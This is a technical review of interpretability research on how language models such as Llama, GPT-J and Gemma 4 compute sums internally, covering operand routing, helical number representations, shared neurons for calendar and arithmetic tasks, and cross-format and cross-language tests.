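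Arithmetic may depend on very few attention heads. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) reports switching off each head of Llama-7B in turn. For 976 of 1,024 heads, average accuracy on two-digit arithmetic barely fell. Switching off only head 22 in layer 17 cut accuracy on addition from 96.8% to 42.9%.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, tested operands more directly in GPT-NeoX-20B. They swapped attention outputs at the last token between prompts that differ in one element, such as 78 + 62 and 78 + 93, and concluded that attention in layers 12 to 19 brings information about these elements to the last token. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the vector at an intermediate layer to show which token the model would rank highest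 if it stopped there. The first operand was the top token after at least one attention layer in 49% of the prompts, and the second in 45%. Neither was ever the top token after an MLP.

In 64% of cases, the logit lens detected only one of the two operands. Baeumel and colleagues infer that the model treats this operand as the input to a function and holds the other implicitly. But the logit lens detects a number only if the model encodes it in the same form as an answer, so a simpler explanation is that the second operand is present in another form.

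### When and where the operands meet

The results so far leave open whether the model also adds at the second operand. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested this by removing as much communication between positions as Llama-3-8B could tolerate. They worked in three stages, counting layers from 0:

- Up to layer 14, no position learns anything specific about the others. At each position, they substituted an average over many prompts with the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. The vector at 35 still encodes 35, and the fact that it belongs to an addition, but carries no trace of 17.
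- In layers 15 and 16, the last token can attend to every position, while the others can attend only to themselves.
- From layer 17 on, the last token can also attend only to itself.

Every position keeps access to the marker at the start of the text, because the model fails without it. This reduced model can combine 17 and 35 only at the last token. Of the prompts that the full model solved, it still solved 85.4% of those in the form "A + B =" and all of those in the form "The sum of A and B is". For most of these prompts, then, the model does not need to add the numbers at the second operand.

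The full model may not add in the same way as the reduced model, so Mamidanna and colleagues also blocked the last token's attention to earlier tokens in the full model, one layer at a time. Blocking it in layer 15 greatly reduced performance on every arithmetic task, and blocking it in layer 16 did so on all but two. Head 13 in layer 15 and head 21 in layer 16 attend to individual operands. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) identifies the same two heads as important for all four operations.

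The pattern is less clear in GPT-J and on other kinds of prompts. GPT-J needed eight layers of transfer instead of two, and its reduced version solved only 64.7% of the additions that the full model got right. In Llama-3-8B, the reduced model failed almost completely on word problems about cookies and on short Python programs, although the full model solved nearly all of them. Such prompts apparently require the earlier tokens to exchange information before any of it reaches the last token.

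Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found the same boundary with a different method. Yan copied the last token's whole vector from one addition problem, the donor, into another, using numbers with up to three digits. Copying after layer 16 never transferred the donor's answer, while copying after layer 17 always did. Switching off all attention from layer 18 onward left at least 99.9% of answers correct, but switching it off from layer 17 onward reduced accuracy to about zero. Yan counts layers from 1, so Yan's layer 17 is layer 16 in Mamidanna and colleagues' numbering.

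By this point the last token holds enough information to produce the sum, though it may hold only the two operands and not yet the sum itself. Yan found better evidence of a finished sum in later layers by editing single digits of the answer. To turn 423 into 453, for example, Yan subtracted a direction for the tens digit 2 and added one for 5. These edits worked when the directions came from sums with the same hundreds digit, but directions from other sums mostly failed until Yan rotated them to match. The model therefore does not encode each digit of the sum independently of the others.

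*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025), an earlier study of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gives a more detailed timetable. All of its evidence is correlational, as Yan acknowledges, because it uses only linear probes and the logit lens at the last token.

| Information | Where it becomes readable |
|---|---|
| Form of the expression (a + b, b + a or a + a) | nearly 100% by layer 14, even for four-digit numbers |
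| Carries | rising from layer 14, nearly 100% by layer 19 |
| Sum | sharp rise at layer 16, nearly 100% from layer 19 |
| Each digit of the sum | high and stable after layer 28 |
| Answer as the model's top token | first at layers 23 to 31, most often layer 30 |

The sharp rise at layer 16 coincides with the arrival of the operands, so the probe may be doing some of the addition itself. It is also doubtful that the digits appear late. The sum probe had to distinguish ten neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the units digit, so it was already recovering that digit by layer 19. It had 400 examples of each sum, while the digit probes had 1,000 problems in total, so the delay may reflect the probes rather than the model.

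The logit lens can mislead in a similar way. Mamidanna and colleagues found two late heads, head 3 in layer 26 and head 18 in layer 28, whose outputs often decode to the correct answer. But according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), removing either head leaves accuracy at 100%.

### Addition as rotation

Suppose both operands have reached the last token as generalized helices. Adding the two vectors adds their coordinates on the line, so the linear part of 17 + 35 is correctly 52. The circular part is harder because adding vectors does not add their angles. On the circle of period 10, 17 is at 252 degrees and 35 is at 180 degrees, so their coordinates are (−0.31, −0.95) and (−1, 0). Adding these gives (−1.31, −0.95), which is off the circle and points to 216 degrees, halfway between the operands, instead of 72 degrees, where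 52 should be.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add the angles instead, as if turning the hand of a clock. They call this the Clock algorithm, after a method that earlier researchers had found in small networks trained on modular addition. If α = 2πa/T and β = 2πb/T are the angles of the operands on a circle of period T, the coordinates of the sum follow from the angle-addition identities:

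cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 17 + 35, the two circles give these values:

| | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 252°, (−0.31, −0.95) | 61.2°, (0.48, 0.88) |
| 35 | 180°, (−1, 0) | 126°, (−0.59, 0.81) |
| Cosine of the sum | (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31 | (0.48)(−0.59) − (0.88)(0.81) = −0.99 |
| Sine of the sum | (−0.95)(−1) + (−0.31)(0) = 0.95 | (0.88)(−0.59) + (0.48)(0.81) = −0.13 |
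| Angle of the sum | 72° | 187.2° |

On the circle of period 10, 72 degrees means that the sum ends in 2. On the circle of period 100, 187.2 degrees corresponds to 52. The second angle doesn't need to be read precisely, because the nearest other numbers ending in 2 are 42 and 62, each 36 degrees away. This calculation has no separate carry step.

The numbers 52 and 152 fall at the same point on every circle in the helix, because all the circles' periods divide 100. Sums of two numbers below 100 go up to 198, so the model needs the line or another signal to tell such pairs apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many neurons affect the logits with a period of 200, and suggest that this may serve the purpose.

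### Testing the Clock algorithm in GPT-J

GPT-J solved 80.5% of the 10,000 additions that Kantamneni and Tegmark used, Pythia-6.9B solved 77.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B solved 98.0%. They studied GPT-J in detail because its neurons are simpler than Llama's.

Patching 20 attention heads at the last token gave 83.9% of the effect of patching all 448. Patching 11 of the 28 MLPs was enough to reach 95% of the effect of patching all of them. To determine what these heads and MLPs do, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their outputs with helices for a, b and a + b, and compared each one's direct effect on the logits with its effect through later components.

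| Step | Components | Evidence for their role |
|---|---|---|
| Move the operands | 11 heads, mostly in layers 9–14 | They attend to the operands, helices for a and b fit their outputs, and they act mainly through later MLPs |
| Build the sum | MLPs 14–18, perhaps with 4 heads in layers 15–18 | The helix for a + b fits the MLP outputs better from layer to layer, and most of their effect is indirect |
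| Read out the answer | MLPs 19–27 and 5 heads, mostly in layers 24–26 | More of their effect goes directly to the logits |

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested the fits causally. When they restricted each of the 20 heads to the helices of its assigned role, with four heads allowed to output all three helices, the heads kept almost 80% of their joint effect. At some layers, a helix for a + b with nine parameters reproduced the effect of the last-token vector better than 27 principal components did. The model's later layers can therefore use a sum in this form.

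GPT-J could answer 80% of the prompts using only 4,587 of its MLP neurons, about 1%, with the rest held at their average values. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the input to each of these neurons with a fitted combination of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b. The model then performed about 75% as well as it did with the real inputs. The fits depended mainly on a and b in MLPs 14 to 18, and mainly on a + b from MLP 19 onward. This is consistent with the proposal that the earlier MLPs build the sum and the later ones read it out.

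GPT-J's frequent errors of exactly ten seem to arise during the read-out. If the model were losing carries while building the sum, answers that are ten too low should be more common when the units digits add up to ten or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference. The final logits rise and fall with a period of 10, which also raises the logits for the numbers ten above and ten below the correct answer. The logits also tend to decline as numbers grow, which would explain why answers that are ten too low are more common than answers that are ten too high.

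Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices for a and b going into the MLPs and a helix for a + b coming out, but they could not isolate the angle-addition step in between, where cosines and sines would be multiplied. Other calculations have the same input and output. In the "Pizza" algorithm, which researchers have found in some one-layer networks for modular addition, the network starts from the angle halfway between those of the two operands and doubles it. For 17 + 35 on the circle of period 10, it doubles 216 degrees to get 432, which is equivalent to 72 degrees, the same result as angle addition. A helix for the sum is therefore evidence that the model adds using angles, but it does not establish that the model uses the trigonometric identity.

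The case is also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, where the helix for a + b reproduces less of the last token's effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model's gated neurons, which multiply two values, also let it use other methods. Feucht and colleagues later isolated 28 neurons in this model that write to Fourier features of the sum. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* instead attributes arithmetic in Llama-3-8B to many heuristic neurons, each covering only a limited range of problems.

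## One addition mechanism behind several tasks

Some questions require addition but don't state a sum. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 8 and 6 and then converting month 14 to February, rather than by moving six places around a circle of twelve months. It does this with the same few neurons that it uses for 6 + 8. Juan and colleagues asked whether Gemma 4 represents a result such as 52 in the same way for addition and subtraction, and for problems given as text and as images.

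### From August to 14

There were good reasons to expect language models to calculate with circular representations. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent weekdays and months in circles. They concluded from interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that these two models use the circles to calculate. Small networks trained on modular addition do calculate by rotation.

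Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles. The model correctly answered every month question with a sum of at most 12, but only 55% of those that went past December. This is a first hint that the model doesn't add months on a circle, where going past December should be no harder than going past any other month. However, the questions that went past December also tended to have larger offsets, which could also explain the lower accuracy.

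The researchers then trained DAS separately for each task at the last token of layer 18. They searched for the two inputs just before the MLP and for the result just after it.

| Task | IIA for the starting month, day, hour or number (before the MLP) | IIA for the offset or second number (before the MLP) | IIA for the result (after the MLP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
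| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, the IIA for the starting month drops by about 80 points. This one MLP therefore seems to do much of the combining of the inputs in all four tasks. The table doesn't show whether the result at this stage is 14 or already February, because swapping either one would change the answer in the same way.

Feucht and colleagues swapped results between tasks. For example, they used 6 + 8 as the donor and a months question as the base, and exchanged every direction that belonged to either task's result subspace. If the model works with sums in both tasks, it should now answer February, because 14 is two more than a full cycle of 12 months. With swaps at layer 18, the model gave the expected month, day or hour at least 40% of the time in each task. For months, this rate was about the same as its accuracy on comparable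 questions without intervention.

In the reverse swap, the donor is a month prompt such as "six months after August" and the base is an ordinary addition. If the swap transfers the sum (8 + 6), the model should write 14. It wrote the expected sum in more than 60% of cases and never wrote a month. Donors with the same answer but different sums also led to different numbers. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, but the model wrote 3 for the first and 15 for the second. A position on a circle of twelve months could not carry that difference, because it would be the same for both sums.

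The swap raised the probability of both 14 and 114, and the 60% figure includes cases where 114 became more probable than 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs the hundreds place for months, since the sums are always small. This fits the periodic code they found for the sum, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. 14 and 114 fall at the same point on every circle, as 52 and 152 do on the helix, and a months question may give the model no other way to distinguish them.

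Llama-3.1-8B sometimes computes the correct sum but still gives the wrong month. It gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but when Feucht and colleagues moved its layer-18 result into an addition problem, the model wrote 30, which is 10 + 20. Across the month questions it got wrong, 63% of such swaps produced the correct sum. Many of its mistakes therefore arise later, when it converts the sum into a month. The researchers did not study how the model makes that conversion.

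Weekdays fit this account less well. If Monday counts as 1, swaps into addition give numbers 4 too high, as if Monday were 5. In a later steering experiment, the researchers got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0. The two numberings are partly compatible, because if Monday is 5 then Saturday is 10, and 10 and 0 fall at the same point on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, which the model mainly uses for weekdays. But those circles also cannot distinguish a sum of 6, which should mean Tuesday, from a sum of 16, which should mean Friday. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

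### A circular layout without circular computation

The circles that Engels and colleagues described exist in Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues recovered them across the model's layers at the token for the month or weekday. At the last token, where the model adds, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the layer where the result could already be swapped. Their probe searched only the five directions of greatest variation and could have missed a weaker circle, so the swaps that distinguish 3 from 15 are better evidence.

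Intervening on the circle at the month's own token can change the answer even if the model does not add on that circle. Moving August to September there changes the input from 8 to 9, whatever method of addition follows. Causal evidence that a model reads the circle therefore doesn't rule out ordinary addition later. It is unclear whether this also explains the results for Mistral 7B, because Feucht and colleagues studied only one model.

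The late circle, by contrast, does affect which answer the model chooses. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth closed curve through the average layer-28 vectors for the seven possible answers to weekday questions. When they moved Llama 3.1 8B's vector along the curve from Tuesday to Friday, probability shifted to Wednesday, then Thursday, then Friday. When they moved it in a straight line between the same two points, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Layer 28 comes after the model converts sums to weekdays, so these results don't conflict with addition at layer 18.

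Even where the weekdays form a clear circle, the model's early layers may represent them as seven separate states rather than as points on a continuous scale. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the weekday token's vector around the ring in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They also tested whether the space between two days encodes the time of day, using prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the predicted hour. Gupta and colleagues note that statistical regularities in the training data can produce such circular layouts.

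### Steering months with probes for sums

If months questions and additions share a code for the sum, then a probe trained on one should work on the other. Feucht and colleagues trained probes only on prompts of the form "a + b =" to read the sine and cosine of the sum for each period T. They then used these probes to set the sum in months, weekday and hours questions. For a target sum n′, they replaced the two coordinates on each circle with

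α·r·(cos(2πn′/T), sin(2πn′/T))

where r is the distance from the circle's centre in the original run and α is a scaling factor. "Four months after March" has the sum 7, which is at 252 degrees on the circle of period 10. To obtain June, the researchers moved it to 216 degrees, the position of 6, and moved the other circles to match.

In all four tasks, the probability shifted towards the intended answers when averaged over all prompts. The probes were not trained on months, so this is good evidence that the tasks share these directions. It is weaker evidence that the circles are the whole code, because the researchers set α to 10, which made the edited circles ten times their natural size. Vectors that extreme rarely if ever occur in normal use. The method also worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric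 Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the company where several of the researchers work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in a note on the enlarged circles.

### Twenty-eight neurons grouped by period

To find the neurons responsible for the sum, Feucht and colleagues used the result subspaces from DAS. They took the direction that each layer-18 neuron adds to the residual stream, projected it onto the result subspace for addition and kept the neurons whose direction retained more than 0.4 of its length. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, met this threshold. The same threshold selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

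The researchers then set either these 28 neurons or all the others in the layer's MLP to zero and measured accuracy. For the three calendar and clock tasks, the table covers offsets within one cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons active in this MLP | The 28 neurons set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
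| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

The other neurons in this MLP hardly matter, so general damage can't explain the large drops in the third column. But accuracy without the 28 neurons is still far above chance, so other layers must also contribute. When only the 28 neurons remain active, most of the new errors in addition occur with large operands. Feucht and colleagues think their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

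The activation of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls with the sum at a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each neuron writes to the circle with the same period. The model therefore computes the sum's position on several circles in parallel. For "four hours after 18:00", each period-5 neuron writes along its own fixed direction in the plane of the period-5 circle, and their combined output points to about 144 degrees, the position of 22. The outputs of the period-10 and period-20 groups point to about 72 and 36 degrees on their own circles. Two neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones, and switching off just these two moves probability from the correct answer to its neighbours.

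Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two values, which allows it to respond to a sum. In one neuron with period 5, the first value responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second when the offset is 1, 6, 11 and so on. Their product is large only if both conditions hold, in which case the sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate a multiplication of this kind in GPT-J, although their Clock algorithm requires one. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs, with one value depending on the starting hour and the other on the offset. No neurons do this in plain addition, where both values depend on both operands. This may be why DAS could not separate the operands well in that task.

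### From text to images

Gemma 4 processes text and images in a single residual stream. Juan and colleagues gave it 5,050 additions and 5,050 subtractions with results from 0 to 99, each presented both as text and as an image. For each combination of operation and format, they trained a 22-dimensional DAS subspace for the result at the last token before the answer, after layer 43 of 48.

Their first test was direct reuse. To see whether the directions learned on text also control the result in images, they used them to swap results between two image prompts. They measured success on a scale set by two reference points:

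recovery = (IIA with borrowed directions − IIA with random directions) / (IIA with native directions − IIA with random directions)

Native directions are the ones learned on the prompts being tested. Recovery averaged 77.3% between addition and subtraction in the same format, but only 53.2% between text and images, even when the operation stayed the same.

The second test allowed for a change of coordinates. Replacing 52 with 71 changes the 22 coordinates by some vector Δz in text and by another in images. Juan and colleagues looked for a single rotation Q and a single scale α that turn the first kind of vector into the second, by minimizing

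Σ ‖Δz_image − αQ·Δz_text‖²

They then applied the converted changes to expressions that they had not used for fitting.

| From | To | Direct reuse | Rotation | Rotation and scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text addition | Image addition | 30.3% | 53.1% | 79.1% |
| Text subtraction | Image subtraction | 53.4% | 81.1% | 98.3% |
| Image addition | Text addition | 59.9% | 70.4% | 95.0% |
| Image subtraction | Text subtraction | 69.2% | 82.8% | 93.2% |
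| Average | | 53.2% | 71.8% | 91.4% |

An unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch and shear, raised the average only to 96.3%. A random rotation recovered almost nothing, as did scaling without rotation. The failure of scaling alone is weak evidence that text and images use different directions. DAS chooses the axes within each subspace arbitrarily, so even two runs on the same prompts would need a rotation to match. The stronger evidence is the shortfall in direct reuse.

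The fitted scale was about 0.65 from text to images and about 1.28 in the other direction. Juan and colleagues conclude that numerical changes are smaller in images by a factor of about 0.65, but the true ratio is probably closer to 0.7. If 0.65 were exact, the reverse scale would be 1.54. A least-squares fit lowers both scales because it shrinks its predictions whenever the match is imperfect.

The maps can also be applied in sequence. For example, one can get from text addition to image subtraction by changing the format and then the operation, or the reverse. Over all four pairs that differ in both format and operation, either route recovered 79.9% on average, compared with 80.7% for maps fitted directly. The maps would be unlikely to combine this well if each worked only by coincidence.

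### Thirteen directions for the digit after next

All four conditions end with writing a digit, so the shared geometry might only be preparation for that digit. Gemma 4's output matrix has one vector for each digit from 0 to 9. Which digit scores highest depends only on the differences between these ten vectors, which span nine dimensions. Juan and colleagues used this to divide each 22-dimensional subspace exactly into nine directions that overlap with the digit differences and 13 at right angles to all of them. If the output matrix were applied to the vector at this point, those 13 directions could not favour one digit over another.

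The nine readout directions control what the model writes next. Removing the digit differences from the subspace reduced the success rate for changing the whole answer from 69.5–86.5% to below 1%, while removing nine random dimensions left it at 33.9–79.1%. Swapping only the hidden directions changed the full answer as intended in 3.2–6.4% of cases.

The hidden directions still contain the number. Juan and colleagues fitted rotations between conditions on 80 of the 100 possible results and tested them on the other 20. The closest match in the second condition was the correct number 75.5% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Thirteen random directions that avoid the digit differences reached 38.3%. Information about the number is therefore widespread at this layer, but the causal subspace contains more of it.

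The researchers learned what the hidden directions do by giving them a different number from the readout directions. In a base problem such as 17 + 14, whose answer is 31, they replaced the readout directions with those for 52 and the hidden directions with those for 57. These two numbers differ only in their second digit.

- With both parts from 52, the model wrote 52 in 79.9% of cases.
- With the hidden part from 57, it wrote 57 in 69.2% of cases and 52 in only 3.7%.
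- With the hidden part from an unrelated number, it wrote 57 in 8.9% of cases.

The probability of the initial 5 was about 96% whether the hidden part came from 52 or 57. In another experiment, Juan and colleagues supplied the 5 and let the model continue without any other change. In 77.6% of cases, the model's top-ranked second digit came from the hidden part. At the position of the 5, the effect first appeared clearly at layer 45, after attention had read from the edited position. The model thus prepares the second digit before it writes the first, and retrieves it one step later.

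Juan and colleagues describe the hidden directions as a store for the complete result. The whole number can be read from these directions, but the experiment cannot show whether later layers use more than the units digit, because that is the only digit left to write when results are below 100. The directions had much the same geometry when the model only had to repeat a number from the prompt, so they seem to hold the number the model is about to write, whether it calculated or copied that number.

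### Differences between models

Periodic features are less important in Gemma 4 than in Llama. Juan and colleagues ranked the directions of each model's result subspace by how closely they align with Fourier features. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping the top 11 directions recovered 84% of the subspace's full effect. In Gemma 4, swapping the top 11 recovered 23%, swapping the other 11 recovered 7%, and the rest of the effect appeared only when all 22 were swapped together. The comparison somewhat favours Llama, because 11 directions are more than two thirds of its 16-direction subspace but only half of Gemma 4's. But steering showed a similar contrast. Setting the Fourier features to a chosen value made that value the top answer in 52% of attempts in Llama and about 5% in Gemma 4, which is near chance. Visible circles in a model's vectors are therefore a poor guide to how much the model relies on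 them.

The division between readout and hidden directions also appeared in a second model, Ministral-3-14B, though control was weaker. Swapping subspaces of 32 directions changed the full answer as intended in 29.9–40.1% of cases. Replacing only the hidden part barely changed the probability of the first digit (97.9% before, 97.1% after). But the model then chose the replacement's second digit in 38.9% of cases, up from 5.3%, which is as often as it had chosen the original second digit before the replacement. The replication did not include the causal comparison between direct reuse and rotation, so the finding that text and images need different directions to control the answer comes from Gemma 4 alone.

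### Same neurons, same directions or same geometry

In Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours all depend on the same 28 neurons at layer 18 to do the adding. The tasks also share directions to a considerable extent, since probes for sums can steer answers about months. Their result subspaces overlap far more than random ones do. However, Feucht and colleagues always swapped the combined directions of both tasks, so they did not show that the subspaces coincide.

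In Gemma 4, directions learned on addition largely work for subtraction in the same format, and vice versa. The two subspaces still differ considerably, with an overlap of 0.45 in text, where 1 would mean they were identical. Text and images share a geometry but in different coordinates. It is unknown whether any of these conditions, addition or subtraction, text or images, share neurons. Juan and colleagues measured the result at layer 43, after it becomes clearly readable in text around layer 35, so Gemma 4 might calculate 17 + 35 and 91 − 39 with entirely different components and still store 52 in the same arrangement.

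## Numerals, number words and languages

"7", "seven" and "siete" name the same number, but a model receives them as different tokens. It could answer correctly in several formats without converting them all to one internal quantity. Gemma 4, for example, stores results from text and from images in the same arrangement but along different directions. For numerals and number words, the strongest evidence is about the answer. In Llama models, activations from one format can change or correct the answer the model writes in the other. The evidence about operands comes mostly from probes, and there seems to be no direct test between two natural languages.

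### Similar vectors and shared probes

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, compared the vectors that language models compute for expressions such as "5+3" and "five plus three". Exact translations had very similar vectors, as expected, since the starting vectors of "5" and "five" already resemble each other. The comparison of "5+3" with "two plus six" is more informative because they have the same value but no number in common. Such pairs also had more similar vectors than pairs with different values. However, the pairs with different values include sums of very different size, so the result could arise even if the vectors encoded only approximate size.

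Wu and colleagues also applied the logit lens to unfinished equations such as "8=5+". Up to about layer 25, it gave "3" and "three" similar probabilities, although only the numeral fits the context. In later layers, it gave "3" a much higher probability than "three".

Levy and Geva tested whether their digit circles carry over to number words by applying the probes they had trained on numerals to the words "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B. At layer 14, the best layer, the probes read 35 of the 51 numbers correctly (68.6%), where guessing would get about one right. The model therefore represents the digits of "twenty-two" partly along the same directions as those of 22, but the test doesn't show that the model uses these directions.

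A probe trained on two notations at once is weaker evidence of a shared representation than a probe that is trained on one and works on the other. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* reports a linear probe for size that was trained on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation and was nearly perfect on synthetic prompts. A probe trained only on decimals explained 56% of the variance for scientific notation, and the reverse transfer explained 34%. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a jointly trained probe can find directions that work for both notations even if the model mainly uses different directions for each.

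### Changing an answer from another format

Wu and colleagues then tested the shared representation by intervention. They tried to make Llama-2 and Llama-3 write 2 instead of 3 in the equation "4=1+3", using a change computed from English sentences. In "Eight equals to five plus", for example, the next word should be "three", so the vector at the last token represents the upcoming "three". They took the difference between such vectors for "three" and for "two", and used it to shift the vector at the plus sign of the numeral equation. At the best shift strength, the model wrote the smaller number and then completed the equation with "+1" in more than 90% of cases.

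This is causal evidence that the two formats share a direction for the number the model is about to write. It is weak evidence about numbers the model reads, because the intervention came at layer 25 of Llama-3 and layer 30 of Llama-2, shortly before the output. Once "4=1+2" is in the text, the model can work out from it that "+1" is missing. The added "+1" is therefore not clear evidence for Wu and colleagues' interpretation that the intervention affects the model's reasoning.

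Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for individual neurons shared across formats. They gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as bare expressions, Python code and word problems. The answer was always a numeral, so the study mainly varied the text around the numbers. In Llama-3-8B, layer 19 was the first layer at which a linear probe could read the answer in more than half of cases, for all three formats.

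For each format, the researchers ranked the neurons in layer 16 and later by their importance at the last token. They estimated each neuron's importance from gradients, then patched the top 2,000 neurons in each layer one at a time. They measured overlap by dividing the number of neurons in all three formats' top lists by the number in at least one. Overlap was greatest among the most important neurons. It peaked for lists of about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, less than 1% of each layer in Llama-3-8B, and fell as the lists grew longer.

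The shared neurons also tend to respond to the same kinds of numerical patterns, such as a range of results or a particular last digit. For addition, 53.9% of them fell into exactly the same categories in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%.

Naganna and colleagues then tested whether the shared neurons are sufficient and necessary. In the first test, they replaced all other MLP neurons from layer 16 onward with their average activations. In the second, they replaced only the shared ones. They scored both with

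faithfulness = (s after replacement − s fully ablated) / (s intact − s fully ablated)

where s is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, and "fully ablated" means that every attention head and MLP neuron has its average activation. For addition and subtraction, about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer brought faithfulness close to that of the intact model. Multiplication and division needed more. Replacing only the shared neurons quickly reduced faithfulness, while replacing equally many random neurons had little effect.

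The score s can be high even when the answer is wrong. If the correct number has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, s is still 0.95. The tests also leave attention and the earlier layers intact, so they cover only the last part of the calculation. Mamidanna and colleagues' reduced model failed on word problems and code, which suggests that the formats differ more in how the operands reach the last token.

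Llama-3-8B sometimes solves a calculation in code but not as a bare expression. In multiplication, for example, it was right on 96.9% of code prompts and 75.4% of bare expressions. The researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, with the same operands in both. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction. It corrected 80–85% in multiplication and about 90% in division when the successful prompt was a word problem, but results for division were less consistent when that prompt was code. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

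The repair shows that the rest of the model uses the shared neurons in the same way in different formats. It doesn't establish Naganna and colleagues' conclusion that failures come from wrong activations in a shared circuit rather than from the use of different circuits. Both runs have the same correct answer, and many of the shared neurons respond to the result. Copying their activations may therefore just supply the finished answer, which would correct the failed run whatever had gone wrong in it.

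A donor with different operands would be more informative. If the donor is 21 + 42 in code and the base is the bare expression 17 + 35, an answer of 63 would mean that the neurons carry a specific number across formats. Naganna and colleagues describe a condition with mismatched operands, but when they discuss the results, they compare the matching donors only with random neurons.

### Number words in three languages

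de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, replaced the numerals themselves. They gave 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The problems had two or three operands of two or three digits. For each format, they identified the 1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to the difference between the model's answers to problems such as "44 + 22 =" and "44 − 22 =". They used the model's own answers, even when these were wrong.

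The overlap in the table is the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in at least one. The last column shows roughly what share of each selection is also in the other. Two random selections would share about 1% of their neurons.

| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with digits | Neurons in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
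| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

The overlap is far above chance, but most of the selected neurons differ between formats. Some of this difference may come from the format of the answers. Each prompt began with a solved example in its own format, so the model presumably had to answer prompts written in words with words, and a neuron that favours the token 66 may be of little use for writing "sixty-six".

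Models with more overlap were also more accurate on English words (r = 0.75) and Spanish words (r = 0.58), but the trend for Italian was not significant. These correlations do not show that the shared neurons cause the correct answers. When a model gets most Italian problems wrong, the neurons selected for Italian mainly reflect how it produces wrong answers, and this alone could reduce the overlap.

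Comparing individual problems gives better evidence, because it holds the model and the language fixed. In English, correct answers relied more on the digit neurons than wrong ones did in 12 of the 13 models, with a median correlation of 0.38. Answers were almost always wrong when these neurons contributed little, and more often right, though not reliably, when they contributed a lot. Patching the neurons directly confirmed that their causal effect predicts success. For Llama-3.1-8B, their contribution explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness in English, about as much as the model's uncertainty over its next token (11.9%). In Spanish, their contribution explained only 5.3%, compared with 20.4% for uncertainty.

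### Swapping between languages

Researchers have used activation patching to move the meanings of ordinary words between languages. In one *RomanLens* (2025) example, the base prompt asks for a translation of "sun" from French to Hindi, while the donor prompts translate "elephant". If the early and middle layers hold the concept separately from the language, copying vectors from the donor prompts into those layers should make the model write the Hindi word for "elephant". *When Meanings Meet* (2026) uses the same method to study how shared concepts emerge during training. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) copies vectors from English runs into failed runs in other languages to test whether this corrects the model's answers to multiple-choice questions.

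No published study appears to have done this with a quantity in a calculation. A test could use "diecisiete más treinta y cinco" (17 + 35) as the base and "twenty-one plus forty-two" (21 + 42) as the donor, and swap only the first operand. If the model represents quantities the same way in both languages, it should answer "cincuenta y seis" (56), the sum of 21 and 35. The model would have to be good at Spanish sums, since such experiments keep only prompts that it solves.

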